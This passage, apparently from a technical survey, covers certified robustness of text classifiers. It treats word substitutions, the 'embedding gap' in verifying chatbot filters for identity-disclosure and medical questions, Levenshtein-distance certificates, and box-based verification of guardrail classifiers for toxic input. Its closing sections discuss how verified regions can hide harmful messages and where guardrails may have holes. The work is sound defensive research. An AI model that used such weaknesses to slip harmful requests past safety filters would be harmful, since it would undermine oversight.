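The true robust accuracy lies between the two figures in each row, so we know it almost exactly for the last network. Computing that network's 1,000 certificates took 5 seconds, while the search took over three hours. Accuracy on unmodified reviews fell from 89% with ordinary training to 81%. One ordinary network had changed its answer when "discovered" replaced "found" in "I've finally found a movie worse than".

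### Where the substitutes came from

Jia and colleagues adapted their substitution sets from earlier work by Alzantot and colleagues, who had asked people whether altered texts kept their labels. Each word can have up to eight substitutes, which are its nearest neighbours in an embedding that keeps words with opposite meanings far apart. Jia and colleagues also exclude substitutes that make the text much less probable under a language model. This filter removes nonsense but doesn't check whether the meaning has changed, since "the movie was bad" is a probable sentence even if the original said the movie was good.

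All substitutes must be neighbours of the original word. If neighbours of neighbours were also allowed, the meaning could change greatly. Jia and colleagues found that such chains connected 19,122 words in a vocabulary of 50,000, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Without the language model filter, these chains also prevent any useful classifier from being robust at every text, just as chains of single-step pixel changes do for images.

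Whether a substitution preserves the class also depends on the task. Jia and colleagues certified 72.7% of test examples in a second dataset, SNLI, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A premise that supports "the food was good" may not support "the food was the best", although both count as praise in a review.

In parallel work by other researchers on the same problem, *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) covers replaced characters as well as synonyms. It starts with a simplex, a shape whose corners are the permitted changes, and then applies intervals. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that intervals were too loose to use for BERT, and instead certifies 76.45% of IMDB reviews with a method based on randomised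 smoothing.

### A pipeline for whole sentences

People rarely rephrase a question by replacing one word at a time. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) study two tasks in which a chatbot has to recognise a question however it is worded. In the first, the user asks whether they are talking to a machine, which some laws require a chatbot to disclose. In the second, the user asks for medical advice that the chatbot should not give.

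Their method has six steps:

1. Generate variants of each question. Simple programs add typing errors and repeat, delete or reorder words. Language models reword the whole sentence.
2. Convert the original and its variants into sentence vectors, which have 30 numbers in the main experiments.
3. Enclose these vectors in a box, rotated to fit them closely. A convex hull would fit better, but computing one in 30 dimensions takes too long.
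4. Train a small classifier to give the right answer throughout the boxes.
5. Use a verifier to check each box.
6. Check which other sentences have vectors inside the boxes.

For example, "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" and six altered versions of it give seven vectors and one box. The proof covers only the small classifier and takes the vectors as given, because the language model that produces them is far too large to verify.

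The last step is needed because of what Casadio and colleagues call the embedding gap, the mismatch between a region of vectors and the meanings of the sentences it is supposed to represent. A verifier can prove a claim about every vector in a box, but nobody can list the sentences that correspond to those vectors. The box may contain no new sentences, or sentences that mean something else.

They call the share of new variants that fall inside the shapes generalisability. The table compares it with the share of shapes that the verifier ERAN could prove safe for a classifier with ordinary training:

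| Shape | Robot questions: proved | Robot questions: variants inside | Medical: proved | Medical: variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ ball, ε = 0.005 | 88.7% | 1.95% | 97.9% | 0.09% |
| L∞ ball, ε = 0.05 | 0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Box around altered words | 1.8% | 47.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Box around reworded sentences | not tested | not tested | 50.1% | 28.7% |
| One box for the whole class | 0% | 50.9% | 0% | 37.1% |

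The smallest balls have by far the highest share of proofs, but for the medical questions they contain only 10 of 11,209 variants. The proofs cover hardly any sentences beyond the originals, so the 97.9% does not show that the classifier is almost completely safe.

Boxes around reworded medical questions contain about as many variants as the larger balls, but ERAN proved ten times as many boxes safe. The boxes also have about 200 times the volume of the balls, so their shape must account for the difference. Marabou, a complete verifier, raised the share of boxes proved safe to 61.6%. For a classifier trained on the boxes, Marabou proved 82.2% safe and α,β-CROWN proved 88.4%.

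The count of variants probably makes the boxes look better than they are, because Casadio and colleagues generated the new variants from the same original questions, and by much the same methods, as the variants that define the boxes. A real user's question could easily fall outside the boxes.

This problem is more obvious in their later experiments, which combine typing errors, altered words and rewordings by the language model Vicuna. For the best medical classifier, Marabou verified 73.5% of the boxes, and the verified boxes contained 70.6% of the variants. The two figures are probably close because each variant lies in the box for its own question, so verifying a box adds its variants to the count. If so, the 70.6% does not estimate how many medical questions from new users would be covered.

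### Verified boxes with the wrong sentences

Casadio and colleagues also searched the verified boxes for sentences of the other class. They call the share of boxes with at least one such sentence the embedding error. None of the 989 medical boxes had one. For the robot questions, the highest embedding error was 0.09%, or 3 of 3,400 boxes.

Only verified boxes can add to this count, and Marabou had verified about 744 of the 3,400, so the rate among verified boxes is about 0.4%. This is still low, but it includes only the sentences that Casadio and colleagues tested, and other boxes may have errors that nobody has found.

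One verified box for robot questions contained "You a chump", a variant of "Are you a chump?". Another example was "if a computer can feel, does that make it a machine or a person", which no longer asks about the chatbot, although the original question asked whether "you" are a computer or a human. The classifier provably treats these sentences as requests for the chatbot to disclose its identity. The certificates are valid, as they were for the digits that Tramèr and colleagues redrew, but the classifications are wrong according to the dataset's labels.

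Some of those labels are doubtful. The dataset labels "are robot you you a" as not requiring disclosure, although an ordinary robot question with its words scrambled could look much the same.

How much an error matters depends on what the box represents. A chatbot that unnecessarily explains that it is a machine may mildly annoy the user, but if a box of supposedly harmless questions contains a dangerous one, the proof guarantees that the filter lets it through. Casadio and colleagues therefore recommend verifying boxes for the class that the system must catch.

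### Who checks that the meaning stayed the same

Wrong sentences can enter a box at the first step, when a program or language model generates the variants. Vicuna reworded "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about the chatbot's identity. It also turned "Hair loss!" into "Baldness is upon thee!", which keeps the topic, but a patient is unlikely to write it.

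Casadio and colleagues asked two people to compare 290 variants with their originals. For Vicuna's rewordings of robot questions, one person judged the label wrong in 20% of cases and the other in 24%. The simpler changes to characters and words caused far fewer problems. The two people often disagreed about which variants had kept their label, and the correlation between their judgements was only 0.29. A box built from variants that one person approved might therefore include some that another person would reject.

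People cannot read tens of thousands of variants, so the researchers also tried an automatic filter. It removes a variant if the cosine of the angle between its vector and the original's is too low. With this filter, the share of verified boxes for robot questions rose from 15.9% to 21.9%. This is useful but weak evidence about meaning, because the filter relies on the embedding whose errors it is supposed to catch. The filter kept 67% of Vicuna's rewordings of robot questions with one embedding and 82% with another.

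A language model could instead check whether both sentences belong to the same class. Casadio and colleagues did not use one this way, but they tested whether Vicuna could recognise the two kinds of question from an instruction alone. Its F1 score (a combined measure of missed questions and false alarms) was only 55% for robot questions and 64% for medical ones. Vicuna dates from 2023, and current models would probably do much better.

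Tramèr and colleagues' lemma about aligned distances implies that a perfect judge would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. A large language model could still be a useful, imperfect judge, because it is needed only while someone builds the boxes. The small classifier can then run quickly and have a proof. But if the judge misjudges a kind of sentence, its mistakes become part of the specification, and the verifier cannot detect them. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska suggest having language models generate variants and people approve them, which is slower but keeps a person as the oracle.

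### Text certificates in 2025 and 2026

One way to avoid the embedding gap is to define the region by the text itself. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) train convolutional classifiers with a limit on how much each edit can change the output. This limit is a Lipschitz constant, like the one Wu and colleagues used for images. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains how it gives a certified radius from a single run.

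On AG-News, a set of news articles in four classes, their method certified 38.80% of texts against one edit and 13.93% against two. These shares are modest, but the region contains only texts that somebody could type. A text of 100 characters, using 27 symbols, has only about 5,300 texts within one edit, so running the classifier on all of them could also prove it safe there. There are roughly 14 million within two edits, which makes a method that needs only one run much more useful. One edit rarely changes the topic of a news article, but it can reverse the sentiment of a review by turning "now good" into "not good".

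For large language models, researchers still mostly rely on random samples. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies a model's answers against word substitutions with a form of randomised smoothing, using 1,000 altered copies of each input. The substitutes come from the dictionary WordNet, neighbouring word vectors and specialist word lists. One of its test sets consists of mathematical word problems, where replacing "more" with a loosely related word could change the right answer.

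Some papers use the word "certified" for results that are not certificates. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) trains classifiers to have small first and second derivatives, and reports a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% on a collection of questions from Yahoo. But this is the share of correctly answered questions whose answers stayed correct under one particular attack, so other substitutions might still succeed. Since the classifier's ordinary accuracy was 63.3%, it answered about 57% of all questions correctly both before and after the attack.

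Their theorem bounds how far the output can change by adding a term for the second derivatives to one for the first. But the first term is already enough if it bounds the derivatives everywhere between the two inputs, as the theorem assumes for an unbroken region of vectors. The extra term can only loosen the guarantee, though training with it may still make a classifier harder to attack.

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) apply boxes to guardrail classifiers, which screen the messages people send to a language model. They trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, to recognise toxic text. For each one, they took the vectors that 10,000 harmful messages produce just before the last layer and enclosed them in one or more rotated boxes.

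The check is simple because only the last layer remains. The score rises or falls steadily with each coordinate, so the lowest score in a box is always at a corner. To find that corner, one takes the end of each coordinate's range that gives the lower score. If the score there is above the threshold, the classifier catches everything in the box.

Every box failed, but this doesn't establish that all three classifiers have "safety holes", as Kezins and colleagues conclude. The worst corner combines the least harmful-looking value of every coordinate, and possibly no message produces such a vector. The boxes also represent harmful text poorly. A single box for the Llama classifier contained only 23% of the harmful messages the researchers set aside for testing.

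Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell-shaped distributions, which give less weight to empty corners, to the vectors and calculated how much of the harmful text the classifiers would catch. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, they report coverage of 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These figures depend on how well the fitted distributions match real messages. For the boxes, they acknowledge that they cannot turn a failing vector back into text, so they have no message to use in testing whether the hole is real.
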